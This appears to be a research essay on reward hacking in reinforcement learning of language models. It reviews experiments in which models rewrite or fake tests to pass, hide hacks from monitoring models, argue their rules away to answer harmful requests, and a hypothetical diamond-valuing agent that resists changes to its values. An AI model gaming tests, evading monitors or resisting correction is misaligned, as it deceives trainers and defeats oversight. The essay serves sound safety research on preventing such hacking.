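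Suppose an attempt earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and a share *m* of the attempts at a problem pass. GRPO reinforces an attempt according to its *advantage*, which is how far its reward is from the group's average in standard deviations. As *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, the advantage of a passing attempt simplifies to

√((1 − *m*)/*m*).

A successful hack gets the same advantage as an honest solution because both pass the tests. The advantage is 3 when a tenth of the attempts pass, 0.33 when nine-tenths pass, and 0 when they all pass, so training reinforces a hack most strongly on hard problems.

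Some trainers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division by the standard deviation. The advantage is then 1 − *m*, which is still nine times as large for the hard problem as for the easy one (0.9 against 0.1). According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the division gives very hard and very easy problems extra weight compared with medium ones.

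An advantage of 0.33 is enough to favor the hack, because honest attempts at the same problem have an average advantage of about zero. Nine out of ten honest attempts pass and get 0.33, and the tenth fails and gets −3. On every problem that the model sometimes gets wrong, a hack that always works has a higher average advantage than honest work. A model can also do both, by writing a good solution and adding its own lenient tests in case the solution is wrong.

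*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) presents three environments in which Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, learns to reward hack. One of them has the run_tests() loophole that Deng and colleagues also used. After 200 training steps in an earlier version of that environment, the model hacked about 79% of new problems. On another 14%, it solved the problem but still supplied its own test function.

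### Equal pay and unequal pay

When honest work and hacking pay exactly the same, whichever is more common tends to become more so. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the rate for a policy trained on a single problem. If two answers earn the same reward and have probabilities *a* and *b*, the logarithm of their ratio grows at the rate

(*a* − *b*)(1 − *m*).

The more likely answer's lead grows until every attempt passes. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for GRPO and uses it to explain why trained models produce less varied correct solutions.

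Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 40% of attempts, hacks it in 1% and fails in the rest. If it has one adjustable score for each of these behaviours and training follows the exact gradient, then when failures have fallen to 1%, honest solutions make up 98.8% of attempts and hacks 0.2%. The ratio of honest solutions to hacks has risen from 40 to about 470. If the starting figures were swapped, hacks would outnumber honest solutions by the same ratio. This is the best case for teaching the honest solution first, because being more common at the start is enough for a behaviour to dominate at the end.

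A head start for honest work can prevent a hack permanently only if honest attempts succeed as reliably as the hack. If the hack earns even slightly more reward, the head start only delays it. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that a simple softmax policy trained on the exact gradient eventually settles on the action with the highest reward from any starting point. In one of their examples, three actions earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. A policy that began with a 5% chance of choosing the best action and a 1% chance of choosing the second-best came close to the best policy within 100 steps. With those two chances swapped, the policy first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to leave it. If the best action is a hack and the second-best is honest work, the small head start made the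 hack take roughly 70 times as long to learn but did not prevent it.

A better honest solution delays the hack for longer because it narrows the gap in reward. In the earlier example with two actions, an action that starts at 1% probability needs about 108/*d* units of training to become as likely as the other, where *d* is how much more reward it earns. If honest attempts pass 10% of the time and the hack always works, *d* is 0.9 and the hack becomes as likely as the honest solution after about 120 units. If the trainer first raises the honest pass rate to 90%, *d* falls to 0.1 and this takes about 1,080 units.

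### How soon the model finds the loophole

Training can't reinforce a hack that no rollout contains. If each rollout has probability *h* of containing a hack, the chance that at least one of *K* rollouts contains one is 1 − (1 − *h*)ᴷ. Lochab and colleagues point out that a solution much rarer than one in *K* gets almost no signal and tends to lose probability to other solutions. A rare enough hack might therefore never become common, despite the theorem about exact gradients.

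A model that rarely hacks before training can still find a hack within a few training steps. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its attempts on the run_tests() problems. Each training step used 256 attempts, 16 for each of 16 problems, so the chance of at least one hack was about 21% per step and 90% within ten steps. With 64 attempts per problem, it would be 60% in a single step. These figures are slightly too high because they count failed hacks and assume that the model is equally likely to hack on every problem.

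However, hacking took over only after about 80 to 100 steps. The model had probably produced its first hack long before that, so most of the delay came from the time the hack took to spread. Making the hack rarer doesn't add much to the delay, because if honest training cut the initial rate to a fifth, the model would still have a 90% chance of producing a hack within 50 steps.

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how the initial rate affects the time to takeover. The company trained a small model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, to write stories about an ancient forest, and rewarded one word that the prompt never mentioned.

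| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

The model learned to use even the rarest word, so the hack was not safe at any of the rates in this range. Words also differ in how well they fit a story. "Copper" could describe a key or a leaf, but the model had to change the kind of story it told to include "Tuesday."

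How often a model hacks before training is a poor guide to how soon it will hack frequently during training when other things vary too. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often before training could take much longer to reach *hacking onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks.

The difficulty of the honest task also mattered. In another set of experiments, Prime Intellect asked a model for a short text that met several criteria, such as using no commas, and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When the model had to meet every criterion to earn any reward for them, it almost never did, and "silver" appeared in half of the texts after 38 steps. When only the easiest criterion counted, the model met it from the start, and "silver" took 47 steps to reach half of the texts. It took longest, 77 steps, when the reward was the average over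 seven criteria and the model could keep improving gradually.

The result for the easiest criterion differs from what the advantage calculation predicts because "silver" earned a bonus on top of the open reward. In the calculation, solved problems don't reinforce a hack, since a model that rewrites its tests can't earn more than one that solves the problem. If one attempt in sixteen contains the word and all sixteen are otherwise perfect, the bonus is the only source of variation, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation turns it into an advantage of about 3.9, whatever its size. Teaching the intended solution first therefore offers little protection against a loophole that adds to the full reward.

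### Problem order in SimHack

Deng and colleagues studied the effect of problem order directly. They collected 325 training runs of Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, totaling more than 19 million rollouts. Of these runs, 305 used the run_tests() loophole on 992 medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. Their strict definition of a hack included correct solutions that came with a test function weaker than the real tests.

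The other 20 runs used a "lazy" loophole. The prompt asked for minimal code and showed a few example tests, and passing them was enough for full reward. In these runs, an attempt counted as a hack if it passed every example test and none of the remaining tests, which usually meant the model had written the example answers into the code.

The researchers ranked the run_tests() problems by how the model performed on them before training, and used these rankings to make three baseline orders. One started with the problems the model solved most often, another started with the problems it hacked most often, and a third ended with those problems. The fourth baseline was a random order.

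Since each run with the larger model took around 49 GPU-hours, testing many orders would have been expensive. Deng and colleagues therefore built SimHack, a simulator that replaces the language model with a table. For each problem, the table holds the probabilities that an attempt is correct, a hack or neither. At each step, SimHack:

- draws attempts at the scheduled problems from these probabilities;
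- scores the attempts relative to others at the same problem, as GRPO does;
- updates the probabilities for every problem in the table, because hacking one problem can make a model more likely to hack others.

The team estimated the strength of these influences by fitting the simulator to ten real runs of the smaller model, all with the same random order. They then used it to predict onset in the larger model under eight training recipes. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average. Predictions from five real runs of each recipe were off by 23.5%, because onset varies a lot between identical runs.

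Both methods had zero error on one recipe, which used a lower learning rate. If a run never reached onset, the researchers recorded its last step as the onset, so this recipe was probably easy to predict because hacking rarely took over. Excluding this recipe, the average error is 12.9% for the simulator and 26.9% for the other method, and the gap between them is about the same.

Deng and colleagues then used SimHack to screen curricula they had designed by hand to delay hacking, and tested four promising ones in real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with the four baseline orders. The rate of correct, honest solutions before that point was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. These gains came from real runs, not the simulator's predictions, so they are good evidence that the order of the same problems can matter a great deal, even though studies of accuracy have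 usually found little effect.

The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers say only that they designed the four curricula by hand to delay hacking, so the results don't give other trainers a rule to follow. The baseline average also includes the easy-first order, in which hacking began earlier than in many of the alternatives, so the gain over random order alone could be smaller. Because the learning rate fell during every run, problems placed late changed the model less. On the other hand, if some runs with the chosen curricula never began hacking, recording their last step as the onset would understate the delay.

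The result is also only a delay in hacking. This is useful to a trainer who stops when hacking begins to spread, but it doesn't show that a model trained for longer would keep solving problems without using the loophole. None of these orders had a stage without the cue, because the loophole was open on every problem from the first step.

The early onset of hacking under easy-first order casts some doubt on the proposed remedy, since starting with easy problems seems a natural way to teach honest solutions first. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until last, when few honest solutions compete with the hacks the model has discovered. This conjecture fits the advantage calculation, but they did not test it separately. Alternatively, the easy problems may have taught the model little, because groups in which every attempt passes produce no gradient.

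SimHack also estimates how much hacking on each problem spreads to others. Hacking spread most from a group of problems that included a grid-colouring puzzle, for which the model had written out the answers to three example inputs and returned 0 for everything else. These problems were not simply the ones hacked most often, so ordering problems by initial hack rate may put the wrong ones last.

### When honest reward runs short

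An experiment by Wu and Tang is more direct evidence that honest success competes with hacking. They trained Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) on medium and hard LeetCode problems and let the models rewrite the tests. Both models tried this from the start, but for about the first ten steps their new tests still checked their solutions, and the solutions failed. For roughly the next fifteen steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems. They then went back to rewriting the tests, now using print statements that could not fail, and mostly did this for the rest of training. Wu and Tang call this return a *rebound* and saw it in both models with all five random seeds.

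The middle phase resembles a short honest stage, but it did not protect either model. Wu and Tang suggest that the honest attempts may even have helped the models work out what a passing answer looks like.

They then limited how many correct solutions could influence each training step, from 50 down to 10 out of 256 rollouts, on a mixture of easy and medium problems. Both models rebounded sooner at lower limits. Without a limit, Phi-4-mini kept solving the easier problems honestly and never rebounded, while Llama solved fewer of them and still rebounded. The test varies only the honest reward and keeps the problems and their order fixed, so it supports the explanation that Deng and colleagues proposed for easy-first order.

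Wu and Tang's results also show that a cue-free stage can leave a model unable to solve most problems. When they trained the same models on the medium and hard problems without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 15.2% of new LeetCode problems after 200 steps, and Llama solved 6.8%. If all problems were equally hard, a hack would then have an advantage of about 2.4 for Phi-4-mini and 3.7 for Llama. Even after a full run of training without the cue, hacks would still be strongly reinforced on most problems.

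### Loopholes that work on only some problems

So far the hack has worked on every problem. If it fails on some of them, those problems can push the model away from it. Suppose the hack works on a share *u* of the problems, the overall pass rate is *m*, and the model is equally likely to try the hack on each problem. Without the division by the standard deviation, the hack's advantage is 1 − *m* where it works and −*m* where it fails. The average is

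*u*(1 − *m*) − (1 − *u*)*m* = *u* − *m*.

If what the model learns on one problem carries over fully to the others, training reinforces a hack only when it works on a larger share of problems than the model already passes. Training would reinforce a hack that works on 80% of problems while the pass rate is 30%, but discourage it once the pass rate is 90%. Teaching honest solutions first could therefore do more than delay such a hack, because a capable model would encounter the loophole when hacking already earned less reward than honest work. Training would never discourage a hack that works on every problem, since the pass rate cannot exceed 100%.

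Li and colleagues derived a more general version of this threshold and tested the idea on a transformer with about 100,000 parameters. The model learned 64 multiplication problems, and for each one the scoring accepted one wrong answer as well as the correct one. Before reinforcement learning, wrong answers made up 12.8% of accepted answers, averaged over problems. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each problem accepted a different wrong answer, but raised it to an average of 16.0% when all the problems accepted the same one, with the ten runs ranging from 2% to 56%. Sharing the wrong answer made almost no difference when each problem had its own copy of the model, so that nothing carried over between problems.

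In another version, the model was about equally likely to give the shared wrong answer on every problem. Training suppressed that answer even when it was accepted on half of the problems.

This suggests that a trainer could mix in problems with sound tests throughout training, rather than only at the start. This would work like replay in the linear theory, where a small share of cue-free examples made the protection permanent. But a large model might learn to recognise which problems have the loophole and hack only those. The suppression also depended on the training settings. At the two highest learning rates, even wrong answers that only one problem accepted became more common.

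### When the hack comes first

The opposite order, in which a model learns a shortcut before the main training, has a longer history. Wu and Tang cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that hacking strategies can carry over to new tasks. In that study, models that had learned to flatter users and game other simple tasks occasionally edited the code that calculated their reward.

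*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examined one way this can happen by accident. The model must use arithmetic to combine given numbers and reach a target. It receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and it can edit both. It can therefore pass by solving the problem, changing the target or making the test always return "True". The researchers could check the arithmetic exactly, so they knew which passing answers were real solutions.

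When Khalifa and colleagues applied GRPO directly, only two of eight models learned to hack. They then added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, fewer than 200, were hacks that o4-mini had used when it could not find an answer.

These few examples were enough to change the outcome for some models. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had not learned to hack when trained directly, still almost never hacked after fine-tuning, but their hacking rates peaked at 80% to 90% during reinforcement learning. The examples had little effect on other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly hacked. The examples also influenced which hack a model used. Qwen2.5-7B overrode the test, whereas a smaller Qwen model that had discovered hacking on its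 own changed the target number.

Another experiment varied the share of hacks among a fixed 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In all three small models tested, hacking emerged later when 5% of the examples were hacks than when 10% or 20% were. Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) reached a hacking rate of about 80% with all three shares, so the share affected only the timing in that model. The two Qwen models also ended up hacking less with the 5% share. In one of them, the final rate was about 19%, compared with 45% to 52% for the larger shares.

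The habit also spread to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, some of Qwen2.5-7B's solutions passed the visible tests by exploiting them, for example by writing in the expected outputs. These made up 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests before this training and 38% after it. A model that enters a later training stage with such a habit has already learned the loophole, so teaching honest solutions at that point would be too late for it to learn them first.

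### Starting from clean examples

Khalifa and colleagues also removed all the hacks from the fine-tuning data and repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen2.5-7B. Hacking stayed near zero, and the share of problems the model really solved levelled off at about 78%, the highest of any condition they tried.

This is close to the proposed remedy, since the model first learns honest solutions and then trains with the loophole available. But Qwen2.5-7B had also stayed honest without any fine-tuning, so the clean examples may not have added any protection. A better test would use one of the two models that learned to hack without being shown how. Even at 78%, a hack would have earned more reward on the remaining problems, so the model probably stayed honest because it almost never tried one.

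Filtering requires a way to recognise the hacks (premise 5). In the number game, this takes a simple calculation that the trainer has to do only once. For ordinary programming tasks it takes sound tests, but carefully checking a fixed set of examples may be feasible even when checking every rollout is not.

Imperfect examples can still help if the trainer keeps using them. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same number game with demonstrations of which 10% were hacks. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon learned to exploit the tests. A model that was also rewarded throughout training for resembling the demonstrations hacked very little and was nearly as accurate as one trained on the true reward. According to the paper, this works only when the demonstrations contain the desired behaviour. Like tying the weights to the first solution, the added reward continues to favour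 the earlier behaviour after hacking becomes possible.

Developers can also train a model on examples based on known hacks before reinforcement learning starts. The developers of MiMo found that their coding agents looked up published fixes for the bugs they were supposed to repair. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that adding examples based on such cases to an earlier stage of training improved the model's behaviour. The developers also screened the training environments for loopholes and audited the runs, so the contribution of the early examples can't be determined from the final model.

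A direct test of the remedy would use the real tests for, say, the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, then open the run_tests() loophole on every problem and record when hacking takes over. The fair comparison is a run in which the loophole is open on a random half of the problems at every step. By the calculation above, the problems with sound tests would discourage hacking whenever the model passed more than half of its attempts. The staged run has no problems with sound tests once the loophole opens, so with a capable model, hacking could well take over later in the mixed run.

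## Teaching values before training on rewards that can be gamed

In the experiments on language models, the competing solution was a skill, such as solving programming problems. A skill protects against a loophole only on tasks the model can already do. A value could in principle protect more widely, because a model taught to value working programs would have a reason not to tamper with the tests even when it can't solve the problem. Alex Turner developed a detailed version of this idea in 2022. In a 2026 test of a related idea, a language model still learned to break its rules once training rewarded it for doing so.

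### The diamond proposal

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how a trainer might produce an advanced AI that values diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler, but the problem still tests whether a trainer can choose what a system cares about. The AI in the story eventually kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the only aim is for it to make a lot of diamonds. Turner presents the story as plausible in outline, not as a forecast.

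It has six steps:

1. The trainer pretrains a large network on general data and on recordings of people acting in simulations, some of whom walk to diamonds because they want them. The network now has a concept of a diamond and can control a robot.
2. While the agent is still simple, the trainer rewards it for going near diamonds.
3. The trainer swaps in decoys, including a sapphire, five chairs, a small object and a shiny white object, and penalises the agent for approaching them.
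4. The trainer offers gambles. Choosing two certain diamonds brings a negative reward, while choosing a 50% chance of five brings a positive one, so the agent learns to want more diamonds and not merely some.
5. The tasks become harder, from simple mazes to chess and real-world problems, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each.
6. The agent comes to understand its own training. Because it values diamonds, it avoids changes that would make it value them less.

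The decoys serve the same purpose as a cue-free stage. Suppose a linear model is trained with squared error on a small, shiny diamond, with a target of 1 and three features of equal strength: diamond, shininess and smallness. Training on the diamond alone gives each feature a weight of one-third, so a small, shiny pebble scores two-thirds. If the trainer adds a shiny decoy and a small decoy, each with a target of 0, the diamond feature gets the full weight of 1. With only the shiny decoy, the diamond feature and smallness get one-half each. Turner suggests using interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, to find features that the decoys have not yet ruled out.

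The argument about order begins with the fifth step. A more capable agent will form new concepts, some of which may also predict reward. Turner expects these competing concepts to receive little gradient, because the diamond value already leads the agent to the rewarded actions and leaves little error to correct. This effect, called gradient starvation, normally favours shortcuts, but here it would protect the intended value.

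### Can rewards rule out the wrong goal?

Critics worry most that an agent will learn to value the reward itself instead of what its trainer intended. An agent that understands how its trainer assigns rewards could adopt high reward as its goal and then seize control of the signal, which researchers call *wireheading*. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* argues that reinforcement signals can't rule this out, because an agent that wants reward can produce any behaviour the trainer rewards, so its goal fits the training data as well as the intended one.

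Turner replied in a comment on the essay that an agent pretrained on general data would probably not model its own training process in detail, even if it knew such processes exist. The first rewards would then train a value based on its concept of a diamond. By the time the agent understood its training, that value would already account for the reward, and a circuit for pursuing reward might never form.

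These two positions are compatible because the essay is about which goals fit the data, while Turner's claim is about which of those goals training reaches first. In the toy image task with a perfectly predictive texture, both rules also fit the data, yet networks reliably learned one of them. Turner therefore needs only a claim about the path of training, which experiments can test. The comment suggests locating the concepts that drive an agent's decisions before reinforcement learning, then watching which of them the rewards strengthen.

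The assumption about what the agent knows is harder to defend for current language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning and reward hacking. In the two-layer network analysed earlier, the protection lasted far less time when the cue's weight started larger. It could also be shorter for a model that already represents "the grader" strongly.

Another remedy, based on content, is to let people give feedback on hypothetical situations, an earlier proposal described in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. A trainer could then give a low score to a scenario in which the agent tampers with its reward, and that scenario would serve as a conflict example. According to the essay, this is still not a complete solution, because the agent might try to manipulate whoever judges the hypothetical.

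### Does order matter in a nearly linear network?

A reader commenting on Turner's proposal questioned whether early training has such lasting effects in large networks. The reader argued that each gradient step changes a larger network less, so training stays in a region where the loss is approximately linear. On a linear loss, an example pushes the weights in the same direction and by the same amount whenever it appears, so order would hardly matter. The reader was very uncertain about this, and noted that larger networks usually train on more data, which could restore the effect.

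This reply runs together two kinds of linearity. The theory of very wide networks says that the network's *output* is nearly linear in its weights:

*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*₀ + *φ* · (*w* − *w*₀).

Here *w*₀ is the starting weights, *f*₀ is the output at those weights, and *φ* lists how strongly each weight affects the output on a given example. In this regime *φ* stays fixed. With squared error, however, the gradient is

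−(*y* − *f*(*w*)) × *φ*,

where *y* is the target. The residual, *y* − *f*(*w*), depends on everything the network has learned so far. If a first stage reduces the residual from 1 to 0.1, the next stage begins with a tenth of the push it would otherwise have had. The loss itself can't stay linear over a run that removes most of the error, because its slope has to shrink as the error does.

Training order can therefore matter even in an exactly linear model, as it did in the earlier two-feature example. But the commenter's conclusion is partly right for classification losses, where the starting point eventually stops affecting what a linear model learns. The commenter is also right that fixed features rule out one source of protection, which is that a cue grows slowly when its weights are tiny in several layers.

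A long delay might be enough for Turner, because the diamond value has to survive only until the agent can deliberately protect it. In the extreme case Turner imagines, the agent temporarily sets its own learning rate to zero to prevent an unwanted update. Arguments about the shape of the loss don't rule out this kind of protection, but it requires an agent far more capable of controlling its training than those in the experiments described so far.

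Turner replied to the commenter that reinforcement learning does not simply search for whatever policy earns the most reward. What it reinforces depends on what the agent tries, and early values influence that. This is true, but this influence protects them only while the agent rarely tries the alternatives. The word-reward experiments on language models showed that a behaviour that starts in a fraction of a percent of attempts can still take over.

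Neither side offered measurements of how the effect changes with network size. A direct test would be to train networks of increasing width on the same two-stage schedule and record how long the first preference lasts in each.

### Harder tasks reward other things

A more serious problem arises when the tasks get harder. An agent that wants diamonds but can't solve a maze earns no reward, so there is error again, and training will strengthen whatever reduces it. That may be better memory, curiosity about mazes or a general drive to gain resources, rather than the wish for diamonds.

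Turner expects the diamond value to gain the most overall because a diamond is present at every reward, while each skill helps on only some tasks. But the value gains only if the agent succeeds more often when it pursues the diamond more strongly. For example, if the agent solves a maze in 20% of its attempts, GRPO gives each success an advantage of 2 and each failure −0.5. A habit that appears only in the successful attempts gets an average of 2. A wish for diamonds that is equally strong in all the attempts gets an average of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 0.5, which is zero. A stronger wish seems likely to raise the success rate in the early stage, where wanting to approach the diamond is most of the task, but less likely to do so in a chess game that the agent loses for lack of skill.

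In Turner's story, the agent acquires a drive for power, values related to games, and weak desires for reward and human approval, in addition to the diamond value. The drive for power is strong in most situations because power is useful for many tasks, so starvation evidently doesn't stop every general-purpose value that competes with the diamond value. To Turner, it matters that the diamond value is the strongest when the agent starts to reflect on its values and reconcile them. An agent that chooses mainly by how many diamonds a plan yields would reject a plan to stop caring about diamonds.

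That last step follows if diamonds dominate the agent's choices at that point, but the earlier steps don't guarantee that they will. A value that determines the agent's choices in most everyday situations might not control how the agent resolves conflicts among its values. Turner lists this as an open question, along with whether the concept of a diamond survives large changes in how the agent understands the world. The questions about early training are easier to study because researchers can examine them in current models.

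### Character training followed by opposing rewards

Developers already try to teach language models values, usually by training them to follow a *constitution*, a document that describes how the model should behave. This is called character training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested what happens to a character-trained model when later training rewards the opposite behaviour.

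They used gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with 20 billion parameters, and constitutions with five rules. Three were ordinary safety rules: avoid harm, be honest and never game an evaluation. The other two were to prefer six cheeses common in America over six European ones, and to be pro-America. The original model had neither preference, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked.

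Three versions of the constitution differed in how they justified the rules. One gave no reason, one told the model to follow the rules because its constitution assigned them, and one derived the other rules from American interests. For example, the last version justified avoiding harm on the grounds that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust.

The character training had three stages:

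- The model trained on synthetic documents describing the rules in various settings.
- It trained on its own answers to questions where a rule applied. It had written these answers with the constitution in view, and the researchers kept only those consistent with it.
- It went through 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another language model scored its answers against the constitution.

Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company. They also gamed fewer of the tasks in School of Reward Hacks, a set of short exercises whose prompts reveal an exploitable scoring method, such as counting grateful phrases in a thank-you note. But on software tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, they cheated about as often as the original model. The first stage had taught the models to follow the rule against gaming evaluations in conversation but not in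 this kind of programming, where the later training would test it.

### Learning to answer harmful requests

In the first form of opposing training, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems and penalised them for answering the same requests in plain form. They then tested the models on new requests.

The original model gave seriously harmful answers to 8% of the maths versions before this training and 82% after 60 steps. Character training slowed this increase but did not prevent it. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps and had nearly caught up with the original model by 120 steps.

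Even the slowdown may not come from the rule against harm. A model that went through character training without that rule learned the new behaviour about as slowly as the others. If the rule had blocked the behaviour, this model should have learned faster. The extra training may instead have made the model slower to change in general, or its other rules may have had a similar effect.

The researchers also tried rewarding the model for following the constitution on some of the other prompts throughout this training. This slowed learning further, and the harmful share was 65% after 120 steps. In the linear theory, replaying earlier examples protects the first solution permanently only if no single set of weights can satisfy both the old examples and the shortcut. Here, a model could satisfy both by refusing plain requests and answering the maths versions, because the maths wording indicated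 which behaviour would be rewarded.

In 92% of the character-trained models' harmful answers after this training, the reasoning included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model. The models had therefore not simply forgotten the rules. One answer described a shiv as "just a small weapon". Another treated using stolen credit cards as a non-lethal crime, and so not as serious harm. Putting the constitution in the prompt, or starting the model's reasoning with a reminder of it, did not bring harmful answers close to their earlier level.

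A language model can keep a rule but narrow its scope until the rewarded behaviour falls outside it. This kind of failure has no counterpart in the toy image task, where a network either uses shape or doesn't. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training against known rules may have contributed to recent incidents, including one in which a Claude model kept attacking real computers after arguing that they were simulated.

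### Learning to hack

The second form of opposing training used programming environments that a model could exploit. The researchers measured hacking on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by hacking. On one set, the original model's hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to hack, whether their constitution assigned the rules or derived them from American interests.

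Khursheed and colleagues also mixed questions about the constitution into the training, including some about not gaming a measure of performance. These questions made up about a quarter of each step but did not reduce hacking in the programming tasks. As with the harmful requests, the model could treat the two kinds of example differently, because the questions were single conversations and the programming tasks took many turns. Adding sound programming tasks in the same multi-turn format would be a better test of replay.

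Character training also made some hacks harder to detect. Three monitoring models read transcripts, each set to raise false alarms on 2% of honest work. On the harder software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. This seems to be because the character-trained models hacked on tasks where cheating is harder to spot. The study also cites Colognese and Ward (2026), who gave models a character that opposed cheating and then rewarded hacking. The models that learned to hack anyway showed more motivated reasoning and more often left the hack out of their reasoning.

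### What survived

Some effects of character training lasted. After the reward-hacking stage, the character-trained models gamed School of Reward Hacks about half as often as the original model given the same training. After the harmful-request training, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models lied barely more than before. The cheese preference mostly persisted through both forms of training.

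This resembles the maze agents that kept valuing features of their first goal when those features were absent from the second stage. Nothing in the later training rewarded or penalised a choice of cheese. The preference for America was less durable, and often weakened even when the later training did not reward breaking any rule or when the researchers kept rewarding the constitution.

The three kinds of reason for the rules made little difference to either form of misbehaviour. This is some evidence against the idea that a model will hold on to its rules better if it also learns a value behind them. The test was narrow, because the only such value was loyalty to a country and each constitution went through character training only once. The study also used one model at one size, and trained small sets of added weights instead of all the original ones.

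The results are weaker evidence against the argument from blocking than they seem. Blocking requires the first solution to earn the reward already. In the harmful-request training, a model that kept its value and refused got a low score, so the error was large from the start. The linear model also predicts that training will override the value in this case. The programming environments are closer to the case the remedy is meant for, but a model with a value against cheating still gets no reward whenever it can't solve the task.

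A fairer test would use tasks that the model can nearly always solve honestly for the same reward as a hack. It would compare a model given character training first, one given the same amount of unrelated training first, and one given character training mixed in with the programming tasks. If only the first two models differ in how soon they begin hacking, the difference could come from the value itself.

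### Safety data in pretraining

Character training usually comes after *pretraining*, in which a language model learns to predict a large amount of text. If early training has a special influence, developers might do better to teach values during pretraining, before the model learns much else.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to teach a model human preferences during pretraining. Its most successful method labelled passages in the training text as desirable or undesirable, then prompted the model to produce the desirable kind. This reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback, in which a model learns the undesirable behaviour and then has to unlearn it. This is evidence against leaving the correction until last, but it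 doesn't show that early training protects a model from bad incentives later, because the labels continued throughout pretraining.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues varied the text about AI in the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well cut the rate of misaligned answers from 45% to 9%. The effect was weaker after later training but did not disappear. The study compared different training texts, so it shows the effect of content more clearly than the effect of timing.

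Other results on durability seem to conflict. According to Khursheed and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) found that the effects of training on constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly under further training for capabilities. But Korbak and colleagues (2026) found that some effects of training on safety documents between pretraining and the final stages did not last through training for capabilities. Baines and colleagues (2026) found that a small fraction of conflicting examples in fine-tuning could erase such effects.

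Khursheed and colleagues suggest that earlier character training persisted because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. This explains the first two results and the fourth. It doesn't explain why ordinary capabilities training would erase some effects, although their own models' fading preference for America is a similar case.

To isolate the effect of timing, a developer could train three models on the same safety documents, placed in the first tenth of pretraining for one, in the last tenth for another, and evenly throughout for the third. All three would then get identical training on rewards that can be gamed. Early documents would have the most time to shape later learning, but their influence would also have the most time to fade. The step-size schedule would matter too, because pretraining usually ends with small steps that limit the influence of the last documents.

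### Inoculation prompting

*Inoculation prompting*, a newer method, uses the logic of blocking without changing the order of training. The trainer adds an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes it when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the behaviour likely, training has less error to correct by changing the model's general habits.

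In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers that were always in Spanish and in capital letters. When they stated in the training prompt that the model always spoke Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once they removed that instruction, because the instruction had already accounted for the Spanish in the training answers.

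In the linear model, one weight represents a general tendency towards the behaviour, a second represents the effect of the instruction, and the target is 1. Without an instruction, the general tendency rises to 1. If the instruction already produces an output of 0.8, only 0.2 remains to be learned, and the two weights share it equally if they are equally salient. The general tendency then ends at 0.1, so the model shows little of the behaviour when the trainer removes the instruction. If the instruction had no effect at first, the general tendency would end at 0.5. The method should therefore work best when the model already follows the instruction well, just as blocking works best when the first stage is complete. The instruction corresponds to the noise in Kamin's experiment, and the general tendency corresponds to the light.

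In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward hacking by telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but the instruction prevented *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour begins to misbehave in unrelated situations. The method limits what else a model learns from hacking, whereas teaching it an honest solution beforehand is meant to prevent the hacking itself.

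The two aims can conflict in reinforcement learning. An instruction that permits hacking makes the model more likely to try it, so the model will probably find a loophole sooner. The hack also remains available whenever a later prompt resembles the instruction. In the linear example, the output returns to its full value of 1 when the instruction is restored.

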